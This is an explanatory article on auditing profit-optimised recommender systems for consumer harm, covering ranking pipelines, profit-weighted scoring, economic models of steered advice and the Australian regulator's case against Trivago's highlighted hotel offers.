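# Auditing profit-optimised recommender systems for harms to consumers

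## How a recommender earns money and how it can cost a buyer

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees. On a shopping site, it produces the search results and the row of suggested products; on a booking site, it ranks hotels and flights; in an AI shopping assistant, it chooses which products the answer mentions. These systems help people find things in catalogues too large to browse. They also earn money for the companies that run them, and many rank items partly by how much the company earns from each one. An audit for consumer harm examines whether this leads buyers to options that are more expensive, worse or less safe than others on offer, and what the operator must change if it does.

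There is an established engineering literature on designing rankings around profit. De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023) reviewed 135 papers on the subject in *Economic Recommender Systems*. Some methods raise profit by matching people to products and prices they like, so that they buy more. Others push buyers toward whatever improves the company's figures, and the reviewers acknowledge that these methods may not recommend what is best for the user. The harmful case is called steering, which means moving buyers toward an option because it pays the operator more, when another option would suit them better.

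### From catalogue to screen

Running the most accurate model on every product for every visitor would take too much computation, so a large site narrows down the products in steps. A fast search collects candidates, such as products that match the query or resemble past purchases. Filters remove items that are out of stock, prohibited or otherwise ineligible. Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the visitor is to click on each remaining item and to buy it, and a formula combines those estimates into a single score. The highest-scoring items get the best positions on the page, usually with advertisements in between. The order of the steps varies, and filtering often happens more than once.

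The social network X has published much of its recommender code, which Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. Each time a user opens the main feed, the system gathers some 1,700 posts, predicts how the user will engage with each, removes posts that are old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements. Shops work on a similar scale. *OneRank* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model at the marketplace Shopee that scores up to 4,096 products per request. The advertising system in *OmniPreRank* (2026) starts with up to 16,000 advertisements and uses a predicted-revenue score and business rules to cut them to 400 before the final ranking begins. When the pool is full, that cut removes 97.5% of the candidates, and an auditor who studies only the final ranking formula would miss any cheaper products among them.

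Recommenders are trained on how buyers respond to their recommendations. *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) describes a loop in which a well-placed product collects clicks and purchases, which raise the model's estimate of its popularity, so it is placed well again. Briefly boosting a product's position can therefore keep it prominent after the boost ends. Purchase rates in a company's logs also partly reflect past placement, so an auditor cannot simply read them as a measure of what people prefer.

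### What the score maximises

A recommender's objective is the quantity its builders designed it to maximise. De Biasio and colleagues list the usual ones: clicks, the share of visitors who buy (conversion), sales revenue, a shift of sales toward more profitable items, and engagement with the site. A company's choice depends largely on how it earns money. A retailer such as Walmart earns on each purchase and has reason to favour high-margin goods. YouTube sells advertising, so clicks matter more, while a subscription service like Netflix values engagement because engaged customers tend to stay. Marketplaces and booking sites often take a commission, and some let sellers offer a larger one in return for a better position. Fletcher and colleagues point out that this makes recommendations harder to distinguish from advertising.

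Several of these quantities are proxies for things that are harder to measure. Clicks stand in for interest, and purchases for satisfaction. A proxy can rise while the thing it represents falls, as when a misleading photograph attracts clicks.

To rank by money, the system needs an estimate of what it will earn by showing an item once:

expected earnings per display = P(click) × P(purchase, given a click) × earnings per purchase

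"Earnings" may be the sale price, the retailer's margin or a commission, depending on the objective. Advertising scores also multiply a probability by an amount of money. In *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026), an advertisement's score is the predicted click probability times a bid, and the bid is the product of a purchase probability, an expected sale value and a bidding parameter. *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026) covers advertisements that sellers pay for by impression, click or sale, and its score combines the probability of a revenue event, a price and an advertising rate. The industry quotes such figures per thousand displays and calls them eCPM.

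Live systems usually blend several objectives. Shopee's score, as Tang and colleagues give it, is:

score = a × P(click) × P(purchase) × price + b × P(click) × advertising value + c × relevance

The first term represents the value of goods sold, the second advertising income, and the third how well the item answers the search. Engineers tune the weights a, b and c to balance user experience against business goals. The company then tested the new model live for seven days. It tracked sales value, completed orders and advertising revenue per user, and measured user experience by the share of searches with irrelevant results. All four measures could improve while buyers received goods that broke within a month. A seven-day test is too short to detect that, and the share of searches with irrelevant results is a weak measure of satisfaction.

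Hotel sites have gone further toward including profit explicitly in their rankings. *A Multi-Objective Learning to re-Rank Approach to Optimize Online Marketplaces* (2017) presents a method that reorders hotels for both customers' clicks and bookings and the intermediary's margin, and tests it on an Expedia data set of 1.5 million searches. *MERIT* (2025) presents a ranking model, now in use at the travel site Fliggy, that combines click and booking predictions with a component meant to raise the platform's revenue.

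### A worked example with two kettles

Suppose a shop sells two kettles. Kettle A costs 40, earns the shop a margin of 4 and fails 3% of the time. Kettle B costs 45, earns 9 and fails 9% of the time. When the shop displays A, visitors buy it 10% of the time; for B, the figure is 8%.

| Quantity | Kettle A | Kettle B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases per display | 0.10 | 0.08 | A |
| Sales revenue per display | 4.00 | 3.60 | A |
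| Margin per display | 0.40 | 0.72 | B |
| Average cost to the buyer, failures included | 41.20 | 49.05 | A (cheaper) |

The last row is the price plus the expected loss from failure, assuming a failed kettle is a total loss. That is 40 plus 3% of 40 for A, and 45 plus 9% of 45 for B. A buyer who takes B instead of A is worse off by 7.85 on average, with 5.00 from the higher price and 2.85 from the higher expected loss.

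Only the margin objective ranks B first. It multiplies purchase probability by profit, and is among the earliest profit-aware methods in the survey by De Biasio and colleagues. Buyers would find it hard to change this ranking through their own choices, because B stays first until its purchase rate falls below about 4.4%, less than half of A's. B would also stay first if the shop refunded every failure in full and recovered nothing from the broken kettles, as the shop's margin per display would fall to 0.28 for A and about 0.40 for B.

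A marketplace that takes commission can produce the same reversal. At a 10% commission on both kettles, A earns the marketplace 0.40 per display and B earns it 0.36, so A ranks first. If B's maker offers 12%, B earns 0.43 and moves to the top, though neither kettle has changed. The Australian case against the hotel-comparison site Trivago concerned payments of this kind.

Later methods moderate the formula by admitting only items whose predicted interest exceeds a minimum, or by taking a weighted average of interest and profit. Neither approach would necessarily protect the kettle buyer, because both use the chance that a person buys the item and leave out what happens after the sale.

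### Harms an audit can measure

Official definitions of consumer harm are broad. The OECD's *Measuring financial consumer detriment in e-commerce* counts paying more than one could reasonably expect, unfair contract terms, and products whose quality or performance is worse than one could reasonably expect. Half of the online consumers in its 2021 survey of 13 countries reported at least one problem in the previous year. *Overcoming Hazards of E-commerce Recommender Systems for Social Good* (Kathriarachchi, Alam and Rashid, 2026) connects such losses to rankings. It lists the promotion of profitable products and biased exposure among the hazards, and wasted money and time among the results.

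For an audit it helps to keep five harms apart, since each needs different data.

- Overpayment is the gap between what the buyer paid and the full price of an equivalent offer available at the same moment, delivery and fees included.
- Poor fit means that the product works but suits the buyer less well than another would have. The relevant quantity is consumer surplus, what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus what the buyer pays. No log records it, so auditors have to estimate it from choices, surveys or experiments.
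- Failure or return shows up in warranty claims, refunds and cancellations. A failure-prone option is one whose rate is high compared with its substitutes, as kettle B's is.
- Unsafe goods call for a check against recall notices and safety standards, because a dangerous charger may earn good reviews until it catches fire.
- Lost time includes extra searching as well as the hours a buyer spends on complaints and returns.

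Some of these losses are common and small, while others are rare and serious. *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study for Britain's competition authority, estimated that 72% of UK consumers had a problem within a year that caused them stress or lost them money or time. Of these incidents, 35% involved poor quality, 20% delivery, and 19% a defective or unsafe product. The median loss was £32 per incident and only £15 for physical items, after counting costs, compensation, the product's remaining value and time spent, but the total was £71.2 billion. Consumers took no action in 22% of cases, so a company that tracks only complaints will undercount problems. On safety, the OECD's *The scale of the consumer product safety problem* (2026) estimates that unsafe products cause close to 30,000 deaths and over 5 million injuries a year in member countries.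 In a 2021 sweep of e-commerce sites, 87% of the banned or recalled products that inspectors looked for were still on sale. None of these figures isolates the effect of rankings, but they show what kinds of loss to look for and how large a sample an audit may need.

### Why profit and a higher price do not prove harm

Kettle B might boil faster, run more quietly or last longer when it does not fail early. A buyer who values those qualities at more than 7.85 does better with B, so ranking B first serves that buyer well. Price alone shows which offer is better only when the offers are identical, such as the same hotel room on the same terms. Otherwise the auditor has to account for quality. It is just as easy to assume wrongly that the cheapest item is best for the buyer, when it may be the one that fails its safety test.

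Profit and buyer benefit can also coincide, because an operator paid by the sale earns nothing from products people reject. In *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, Greminger (2022) studied this using Expedia data in which about 30% of searches had returned hotels in random order. Greminger estimated how people scroll, click and book, then simulated other rankings. Compared with random order, a ranking built to maximise buyers' welfare raised it by $12.20 for each person who booked. A ranking built to maximise revenue still raised buyers' welfare by $9.30 per booker, and it increased revenue by 10.5%. Most of that increase came from extra bookings, because placing appealing hotels near the top persuaded more people to book, while the average price rose by only 0.7%.

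There are two reasons for caution. First, Compiani and colleagues used a different model of how people search and found, on the same data, that a revenue-maximising ranking substantially lowers welfare. Greminger argues that their model understates how strongly position affects bookings, which is plausible because the newer model fits the bookings much better, but whether such a ranking raises or lowers welfare evidently depends on the model. Second, Greminger's simulation leaves out sponsored positions and assumes that the site earns the same percentage on every hotel. The kettle shop earns 10% of the price on A and 20% on B, so that assumption doesn't hold there. Fletcher and colleagues list unequal rates among the causes of conflict, along with a platform's own products, powerful suppliers' contracts, fees that grow when suppliers compete less, and the wish to keep users inside one company's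 services. An auditor can therefore learn a good deal by asking early on whether the operator earns the same share on everything it ranks.

Companies have their own reason not to steer customers too hard toward expensive items. Customers who notice may lose trust in the recommendations and leave, a risk that De Biasio and colleagues stress. The risk deters companies less when buyers cannot tell that a better option existed.

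### The four tasks of an audit

The work starts with documenting the objective: the quantities in the score and their weights, the filters and business rules applied before scoring, and the measures the company uses to decide whether to launch a change. For the kettle shop, the essential entry would be that the score includes margin.

The auditor next tests for steering. A pattern-based test checks for a regularity that steering would produce, such as better-paying offers ranking above cheaper identical ones. A paired counterfactual test runs the same case twice, changing only the commercial incentive. If the auditor sets B's margin to 4 and changes nothing else, B's score falls from 0.72 to 0.32 and it drops below A, which shows that margin put B on top. To determine whether this left buyers worse off, the auditor also needs the prices and failure rates.

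Monitoring means repeating the measurements after the test, because prices, suppliers and models all change. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) designed the audit process in *Auditing Recommender Systems* so that results can be compared across dates and platforms. This also lets auditors see whether a platform's countermeasures worked.

The remaining task is to remedy harms, which works best with a trigger threshold, a value of some monitored measure, fixed in advance, at which a named response must begin. One such response is retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer or corrected data. In the kettle example, better data would make the estimates of 10% and 8% more accurate, but B would still rank first because the fault is in the objective. Only a change to the score or a rule outside it would move B down.

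### What an auditor is able to see

How far auditors can carry out these tasks depends on their access. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) distinguishes audits by a company's own staff (first-party), by contractors (second-party) and by independent outsiders (third-party), and sets out Casper and colleagues' scale of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access reveals the whole model, including its learned weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, methods and internal evaluations.

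According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), outsiders typically have black-box access at most, which makes it hard to establish strong claims about a system. They can record prices, positions and advertising labels from public pages and test accounts, which is enough for many pattern-based tests. But they need logs to see margins, return rates and the candidates that were never shown. In *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm*, a brief for Norway's competition authority, Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025) argue that this imbalance of information makes a strong case for auditability and disclosure standards.

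Source code reveals only part of how a recommender works. Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four classes: fully inspectable; visible in logic but dependent on values set elsewhere; visible only as a call to an outside service; and known only by name. They found 13 points in X's release where the running system relied on something missing from the public code. Shopee's formula is an example of the second class. Without the values of a, b and c, an auditor can see that advertising income counts, but not whether it ever outweighs relevance.

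Data that a company hands over can also mislead an auditor. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two prediction models, one for reoffending and one for health coverage, and found that removing or anonymising details about individuals could sharply increase the error in a simple comparison between groups. Neither model was a recommender, but checking whether older or poorer customers get the failure-prone kettle more often requires the same sort of comparison, so an auditor needs records detailed enough to support it.

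## What economic models predict about profit-driven recommendations

Economists have modelled paid and biased advice for decades, and several recent papers apply the same tools to online platforms. They typically assume that the operator knows more about the products than the buyer does, then work out what each would do in their own interest. These models do not describe particular websites, but auditors can use them to identify when profit-seeking hurts buyers and what traces it should leave in the data.

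### Commissions and the cost of a bad match

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, study an adviser, such as an insurance broker, who directs customers to one of two products, A or B. Customers cannot tell which one suits them. The adviser has a private estimate, q, of the probability that A is the better match. Each seller offers the adviser a commission on every sale and then sets a price. The adviser also loses an amount w whenever a customer ends up with the wrong product. This loss can represent a fine, lost future business or plain concern for the customer. Weighing the two, the adviser recommends A whenever

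q ≥ 1/2 − (commission on A − commission on B) / 2w

With equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer. Suppose instead that A pays 4 more than B. If a bad match costs the adviser 20, the adviser recommends A whenever it has more than a 40% chance of being the better match, so the extra commission changes the advice only in fairly close cases. If a bad match costs the adviser 5, that cutoff falls to 10%, and the adviser recommends A even to a customer with an 85% chance of being better off with B. For an online shop, the cost of a bad match, w, would include refunds and the profit lost when disappointed customers stay away.

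Competition between sellers can cancel the bias. Two sellers with the same costs have the same incentive to pay for recommendations, so they offer equal commissions and the cutoff stays at one half. A small w makes those commissions larger without making the advice worse. High commissions are therefore poor evidence of steering, and an auditor should compare sellers' commissions instead. *When Liability is Not Enough* (2022) extends the analysis to bonuses and other payments that do not rise in proportion to sales. These payments, however, bias advice even when the sellers are identical, because the adviser's best choice of recommendation for one customer then depends on what it recommends to others. An auditor needs the whole payment schedule, since an average rate would hide a bonus for reaching a sales target.

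When one seller has lower costs, it earns more per sale, pays a higher commission and wins more recommendations. Some of this advantage is efficient because it shifts sales toward the product that is cheaper to make. Disclosing commissions can therefore backfire in the model. Customers who see a high commission trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product, so both sellers cut their commissions, and the low-cost seller cuts more. If the adviser cares a lot about suitability, the low-cost seller sells too little even without disclosure, and disclosure reduces its sales further. Disclosure improves the outcome when the adviser cares little. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Ottaviani therefore calls disclosure good policy where the broker's future reputation does not matter.

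This efficiency argument against disclosure is weak for anyone concerned with harm to buyers. The sellers in the model charge everything the customer expects the product to be worth, so the customer's expected surplus is zero with or without disclosure, and the gains from efficiency go to the sellers and the adviser.

### Buyers who make mistakes

Inderst and Ottaviani's customers understand the adviser's incentives and discount the advice correctly. Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi (2023), in *Steering Fallible Consumers*, drop that assumption. In their model an intermediary picks one product out of many to show a buyer. The buyer perceives

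true value + mistake

and buys if the impression is good enough, without allowing for the fact that someone chose this product in order to make a sale. Prices are fixed at first, and the intermediary earns the same commission on every product, so it simply wants the purchase to happen. The effect on the buyer depends on what information it uses to choose.

A profit-driven recommender might predict which products have high true value for a buyer, and recommend the best treatment for a condition the buyer has been reading about. It might instead predict where the buyer's mistakes are large, and show a credit card with complicated fees to someone whose messages suggest they will not notice the fees. Or it might predict only what the buyer will find attractive, which depends on both the product's true value and the buyer's mistakes about it. All three raise sales, so an auditor cannot tell from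 a rise in sales which is happening.

It also matters how well buyers judge products. Heidhues and colleagues say that a person "buys reasonably" if the products they would buy from a random selection would, on average, leave them better off. A person "refrains reasonably" if the products they turn down would, on average, have been bad purchases. Hidden fees undermine reasonable buying but not reasonable refraining, because they make bad offers look good.

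| What the intermediary knows about | Weak information | Strong information, fixed prices | Strong information, prices respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | Helps only those who buy reasonably | Helps | Helps |
| Mistakes | Helps only those who buy reasonably | Harms those who refrain reasonably | Harms |
| Perceived value | Helps only those who buy reasonably | Helps those who buy reasonably; otherwise uncertain | Harms |

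The middle row is worrying because strong information about mistakes makes almost everyone buy, including people who would rightly have said no, and the products are no better than a random draw. If prices can respond, the buyer also pays for value that isn't there, and in the model, the loss has no upper limit. Information about true value instead lowers prices, because the intermediary knows the product is good but fears that the buyer will wrongly reject it, so it charges well below what the product is worth.

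Heidhues and colleagues suspect that much online steering relies on mistakes. They point to A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows people different versions of a page. When the search engine Bing moved some text from the body of an advertisement to its title, annual revenue rose by more than $100 million. They argue that the test could only have revealed something about buyers' mistakes, because the product had not changed. That goes too far, because a clearer title can also correct a mistake by helping people notice a product that suits them. They call their conclusions about real practice somewhat speculative, and settling the point would require the companies' own records.

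The link between deceptive products and commissions is useful for an audit. Murooka found that deceptive products often pay higher commissions, so a site that ranks by commission may exploit buyers' mistakes even if nobody has modelled those mistakes. Buyers fare better when prices are transparent and the system responds only to searches they started or interests they declared.

### Recommending a product to people it does not suit

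Buyers can also receive bad recommendations when they are fully rational. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) consider a firm selling one product to two kinds of buyer. Flexible buyers all value it at v_m. Picky buyers value it at v_h if it suits them and v_l if it does not, with even odds. The firm knows which picky buyers the product suits, but the buyers do not. Each unit costs c to make, which is more than v_l. The firm cannot charge the two kinds of buyer different prices in the same sales channel.

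The firm may still recommend the product to some of the picky buyers it does not suit. When it does so, the most profitable fraction of them is

β* = (v_h − v_m) / (v_m − v_l)

In the paper's example, a good match is worth 110 to a picky buyer, a bad match is worth 30, and the product costs the firm 75. If flexible buyers value the product at 100, the firm charges 100, the most they will pay. With honest recommendations, each well-matched picky buyer would gain 10. The firm can use up that surplus by also recommending the product to one in seven of the badly matched picky buyers. Of every eight picky buyers who follow the recommendation, seven then gain 10 and one loses 70, so they break even on average and following it remains rational. If half of all buyers are picky, the firm's profit per potential buyer rises from 18.75 to about 19.64.

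Inflation pays only while the share of picky buyers is below

k / (k + ½ (c − v_l) β*)

where k is the smaller of two amounts: the profit on a flexible buyer (v_m − c), and the inconvenience to a buyer of using the firm's other sales channel, which offers no recommendations. With an inconvenience of 10, the limit is about 76%. Above it, the firm does better by recommending honestly, charging picky buyers 110 and sending flexible buyers to the less convenient channel.

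The same thing happens when a platform makes the recommendations and takes a share of a separate seller's profit. Peitz and Sobolev then consider a regulator's ban on recommending the product to people it does not suit. When few buyers are picky, the ban stops bad matches and lets well-matched picky buyers keep some surplus. When about 37% to 76% of buyers are picky in this example, the platform responds by taking all the profit on picky buyers and leaving flexible buyers to the seller's own website. With half the buyers picky, the value lost per potential buyer rises from about 1.6 under inflated recommendations to 5 under the ban.

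Here too, "backfire" refers to the combined surplus of firms and buyers, and the ban never lowers consumer surplus in this model. A cap on the platform's share of profits can make inflated recommendations more common, because it makes honest ones less profitable by comparison. A rule that tied recommendations to the seller's price could achieve the best outcome for everyone, but to write it the regulator would need to know the seller's costs, the buyers' valuations and the share of picky buyers.

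### Buyers who check

Attentive buyers limit what a platform can get away with, though they do not always protect the inattentive ones. Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, model a platform that can recommend a safe product or a risky one that earns it more. It knows whether the risky product is good. Buyers can find out too, but at a cost in time or effort that varies from person to person. Those who check reject a bad product, while the rest accept it. If the platform recommends every good product, sales of the risky product are

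good products + bad products recommended × share of buyers who do not check

Each further bad recommendation adds potential sales, but it also gives buyers more reason to check.

Suppose first that the platform decides case by case, with no binding policy. Recommending a bad product is then profitable when the share of buyers who do not check exceeds the good product's earnings divided by the bad product's. For the kettle shop, which earns 4 on kettle A and 9 on kettle B, that threshold is 44%. Better reviews or standard product data can make checking easier, which leads more people to check. Under this assumption, easier checking never increases bad recommendations or lowers buyers' welfare.

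Lower checking costs can hurt buyers if the platform commits in advance to a standard that buyers know about. In one of Gao and Ma's examples, 30% of buyers face checking costs that are on average twenty times as high as those of the other 70%. When costs are fairly high for everyone, the platform keeps its standard high enough that many of the 70% accept its recommendations without checking. Once costs fall past a certain point, the 70% check regardless, so the platform stops trying to persuade them and exploits the other 30%. The share of bad products that it recommends rises from about 39% to 92%, and buyers' welfare falls by 6%.

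This reversal depends on how the effort of checking varies across buyers. It can occur when the population mixes careful and naive people, or when a long tail of buyers finds checking very difficult. At any given level of effort, buyers do at least as well with commitment as without it. A shop that retunes a secret ranking every week seems closer to the case without commitment, where transparency helps. A platform with a stable, well-known policy or a long reputation to protect may be closer to the case with commitment.

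### Recommendations that change prices

Even an accurate recommendation can change the price buyers pay. Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025), in *The paradox of platform recommendations*, model two sellers of the same product who compete by choosing how much to sell. Some shoppers land on only one seller's page, and the platform can show them the other seller. The recommendation increases competition between the sellers, which pushes the price down. It also gives shoppers more information about the product, which makes them willing to pay more and pushes the price up.

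Whether buyers gain depends on how widely their valuations of the product vary. When valuations are fairly concentrated, which Garcia Pires and colleagues associate with mature mass markets, the competition effect is stronger and buyers gain. In young or niche markets, a minority may value the product very highly, and the price can then rise enough to leave buyers worse off overall.

The platform's interests often conflict with those of buyers. It takes a percentage of sales revenue, and when goods cost almost nothing to produce, competing sellers already sell more than would maximise that revenue. The platform then gains from recommendations only if they reduce total sales and raise the price, which hurts buyers. The mathematics is sound under its assumptions, but the match between these demand shapes and real niche markets is an interpretation. Some related evidence comes from travel. A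 study by Kaye, which Garcia Pires and colleagues cite in their policy brief, found that personalised rankings helped people discover obscure hotels but also let hotels charge more.

### Bias that nobody intended

In the models above, the operator has a financial reason to distort its advice. Fletcher and colleagues focus on systems designed to give each person the most relevant results, and find that these also systematically favour some products.

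Collaborative filtering, one of the most common methods, recommends what people with similar histories have chosen. It works best for products with many recorded purchases, so it recommends popular items more often than buyers' preferences justify. New products have no purchase history, so they are rarely recommended, however good they are, which gives established products an advantage. Content-based filtering recommends products with features similar to those of products a person has already chosen. It handles new products better, but tends to show people more of what they already have. Systems that sort people into groups can show everyone in a group the same products.

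These biases can cost buyers money. A seller whose popularity guarantees a good position can charge more or spend less on quality. Rivals may cut their prices to win that position, but may stop trying if they have no chance of getting it. Popularity can also indicate quality, however, and a popular product at the top of the page may be the best match. Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell in a particular case whether a product ranks highly because of bias or because it suits the buyer.

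The right remedy depends on why a product ranks low. Taking profit margin out of the ranking score will not help a new kettle that ranks low because nobody has bought it yet. Occasionally showing less familiar products to collect data on them might help, although too much experimentation annoys users. Adding other goals can also reduce user satisfaction, as happened when Spotify tried adding a fairness criterion to its music recommendations.

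Heidhues and colleagues note that a system trained only to predict purchases may learn to favour sellers with deceptive prices, because those prices lead to purchases. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it. An audit limited to evidence of intent would miss it, which is a good reason to examine what happened to buyers as well.

### Patterns that data could contradict

The models predict the direction of an effect much better than its size. In the commission example, the same payment of 4 moved the cutoff slightly or drastically depending on how much the adviser lost from a bad match. Theory alone can't determine that loss for a given site, how many of a shop's customers are picky, or how hard customers find it to check a claim. Most of the models also cover only one or two products, while a real page ranks dozens. Measuring the harm requires a site's own data or an experiment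 with real buyers. The models do suggest what to look for, and each of the following predictions could turn out to be false.

- If commissions steer the ranking, an offer should rise when its commission rises and its price, quality and relevance stay the same. If the position does not change, the prediction fails.
- The effect of commission should be stronger where a bad match costs the operator little, as with one-off purchases that carry no right to a refund. An equally strong effect on products that people buy repeatedly would count against Inderst and Ottaviani's account.
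- Where a seller pays a bonus for reaching a sales target, recommendations of its products should become more frequent when a few more sales would secure the bonus. A steady rate throughout the period would suggest that the bonus has no influence.
- If a ranking change works by exploiting mistakes, the additional purchases should lead to more returns, complaints or cancellations than earlier purchases did. Equal or lower rates, measured over a long enough period, would contradict this.
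- Offers that reveal fees late should rank above equivalent offers that show the same total price from the start. If they do not, the system is probably not rewarding hidden prices.
- Under inflated recommendations, some buyers should see a product recommended even though the operator's own data indicate a poor match, and regret should be concentrated among people with specific needs. If the operator consistently withholds such recommendations, Peitz and Sobolev's mechanism is not at work.
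- When checking a product becomes cheaper, bad recommendations should not increase on a platform that decides case by case. An increase would rule out that version of Gao and Ma's model. A decrease would be compatible with both versions.
- Showing buyers a competing seller's offer should lower prices in mature mass markets and may raise them in niche ones. A price rise in a mass market, with costs unchanged, would contradict Garcia Pires and colleagues.
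- If the bias comes from missing data, a new product should rank below an established one of equal quality even when both earn the operator the same amount, and the gap should close as the new product accumulates clicks and sales. A gap that remains, and varies with the operator's earnings, points to steering instead.

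## Company records and source code: finding out what a ranking optimises

Someone with a company's records can check directly whether payments affect its ranking, because the records list the payment tied to each offer. Such records seldom become public. The fullest published example concerns Trivago, a German website that compares hotel prices from many booking sites. Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued the company in 2018. Each side called a computer-science expert, and the experts worked from source code, written descriptions and a sample of real offers.

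In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia found that Trivago had misled consumers by presenting the offers it highlighted as the cheapest or otherwise the best available. The case was about what Trivago told people, and the ACCC did not argue that ranking by payment was itself unlawful. But Justice Moshinsky had to establish how the ranking worked in order to decide the case.

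### How Trivago chose the offer it highlighted

A visitor who searched for a city saw a list of hotels, each with offers from several booking sites. For each hotel, Trivago displayed one offer in large green type next to a "View Deal" button. Each booking site decided how much to bid per click and paid Trivago a fee whenever a visitor clicked its offer, even if the visitor did not book. Trivago therefore lost nothing directly when a traveller cancelled a disappointing booking. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, bias is strongest in this situation, when a bad match does the adviser little harm.

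Trivago's choice of which offer to highlight largely determined where people went next. According to the Federal Court of Australia's penalty judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), people clicked through from the Australian site to booking sites about 111 million times between December 2016 and September 2019, and about 104 million of those clicks (93%) were on highlighted offers.

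To choose the offer, Trivago's software calculated a "composite score" for each one and highlighted the highest. The score had three groups of inputs:

- for the offer itself, the room price, the click fee and a "priority modifier" that adjusted the fee
- for the hotel, its position in the search results, its past click rate and its average past price
- for the competing offers, the lowest and highest price, adjusted fee and "gain"

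The last two quantities came from simple formulas:

adjusted fee = click fee × priority modifier

gain = predicted click rate × adjusted fee

Gain is Trivago's version of expected earnings per display. It leaves out the purchase step because Trivago earned money when users clicked. None of the inputs described the room, and the experts agreed that the software did not account for features such as free breakfast, bed size and the right to cancel.

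Trivago excluded any offer whose click fee fell below one minimum or whose gain fell below another, so a booking site could offer the lowest price for a room and still not appear on the page. The judge found that this filter was enough on its own to make Trivago's "best price" advertising misleading.

The priority modifier depended heavily on a "landing page score", which Trivago had described to booking sites as a measure of how well their web pages served users. Neither expert in the case had been able to analyse how Trivago calculated the score, and Trivago called no employee to explain it. The judge did not accept that the score worked as described. He added that, even if it did, it would measure the quality of a booking site's web page, not anything about the room.

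The public knows less than the experts did, because they gave their evidence together in closed court and the published reasons leave out the commercially sensitive details, including the minimum fee.

### How often a cheaper offer lost

Trivago supplied data for four Australian capital cities on three dates: 9 December 2017, 3 January 2018 and 5 April 2018. In 66.8% of hotel listings, the highlighted offer cost more than the cheapest one. That figure, which most accounts of the case cite, doesn't show how much more people would have paid. The experts' agreed figures give the following distribution.

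| Price of the highlighted offer | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Same as the cheapest | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% more | 29.9% |
| 1% to 5% more | 16.2% |
| 5% to 10% more | 9.4% |
| 10% to 20% more | 8.6% |
| Over 20% more | 2.7% |

The highlighted price was within 1% of the cheapest in 63.1% of listings, a difference of at most A$2 on an A$200 room. In about 11% of listings (the judge rounded this to 12%), the difference was more than 10%, or over A$20 on the same room. An audit that reported only the 66.8% would exaggerate the typical loss, but the typical loss alone would leave out the travellers who overpaid substantially.

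These figures count every offer Trivago received, including those its filters removed, and the data did not mark the removed offers. The experts therefore could not tell how many of the cheaper offers had lost because of their score and how many had been filtered out. This matters for the remedy, because changing the weights in a score does not help an offer that a filter has already removed.

When the highlighted offer was not the cheapest, it carried a higher click fee than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time. The experts agreed that the difference in fees was the most important factor in explaining these results. The priority modifier was the leading factor in only 2% to 8% of listings, depending on the city and date.

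However, Trivago gave the top place to the offer with the highest fee in only 56% of listings. In about 86.5% of listings, the highlighted price was below the average for that hotel. High fees and low prices often went together, so finding that winning offers tended to carry higher fees would not have proved that buyers lost out.

### Two measures of importance

The experts disagreed most sharply about how much weight the fee carried. Mr Bajanov, called by the ACCC, first studied what raised or lowered the composite score, and found that the room price had the largest effect, ahead of the fee. He then studied what separated the winning offer from the rest. He illustrated the difference with a 100-metre race. Age may explain much of the variation in running times across a whole population, but it may be of little use in predicting which of the fastest runners will win.

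To answer the second question, Bajanov fitted a gradient boosting model, a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Bajanov then used it to estimate how much each input contributed to the predictions. Professor Parkes, called as a witness by Trivago, instead changed the inputs to the actual scoring formula and recorded how the winners changed. They reached very different results.

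| Input | Bajanov: model of observed winners | Parkes: changes to the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Click fee | 52.9% to 59.2% | 33.8% to 44.8% |
| Room price | 0.7% to 1.0% | 45.5% to 60.0% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7% to 18.3% | 4.0% to 13.3% |

The ranges cover the three dates. Both sets of percentages can be correct, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the scoring formula is

score = 4 × click fee − room price

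and three booking sites offer the same room.

| Booking site | Room price | Click fee | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 3 | −188 |
| Y | 200 | 2 | −192 |
| Z | 200 | 1 | −196 |

X wins. If the offers for every other hotel also have equal prices and different fees, the fee alone predicts every winner, and a model fitted to the results will give all the importance to the fee and none to the price.

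Now suppose X raises its price by 5, or 2.5%. Its score falls to −193 and it loses the top place to Y. Price has a strong effect in this formula, but it seems irrelevant in the observed data because booking sites that understand this effect keep their prices close together. Parkes made the same point with apartments in Cambridge. Renters care about the rent, but landlords who charge too much get no visitors, so the apartments still in contention cost about the same and differ mainly in things like natural light.

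In the example, the fee can outweigh a difference in price, so it is more than the tiebreaker between similarly priced offers that Parkes described. If X charges 203 instead of 200, its score is −191 and it still beats Y. A visitor who follows the recommendation then pays 3 more than necessary because of X's higher fee. Justice Moshinsky also doubted that the fee was a tiebreaker when the highlighted offer was substantially more expensive than the cheapest.

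The experts agreed that each method was valid for its own question, and the judge did not choose between them. Bajanov's figures measure what distinguished winners from losers among the offers that booking sites made on those dates, while Parkes's measure how the winners would change if someone changed the inputs. Even on Parkes's figures, the fee was the second most important factor, which was enough for the judge to call it very significant.

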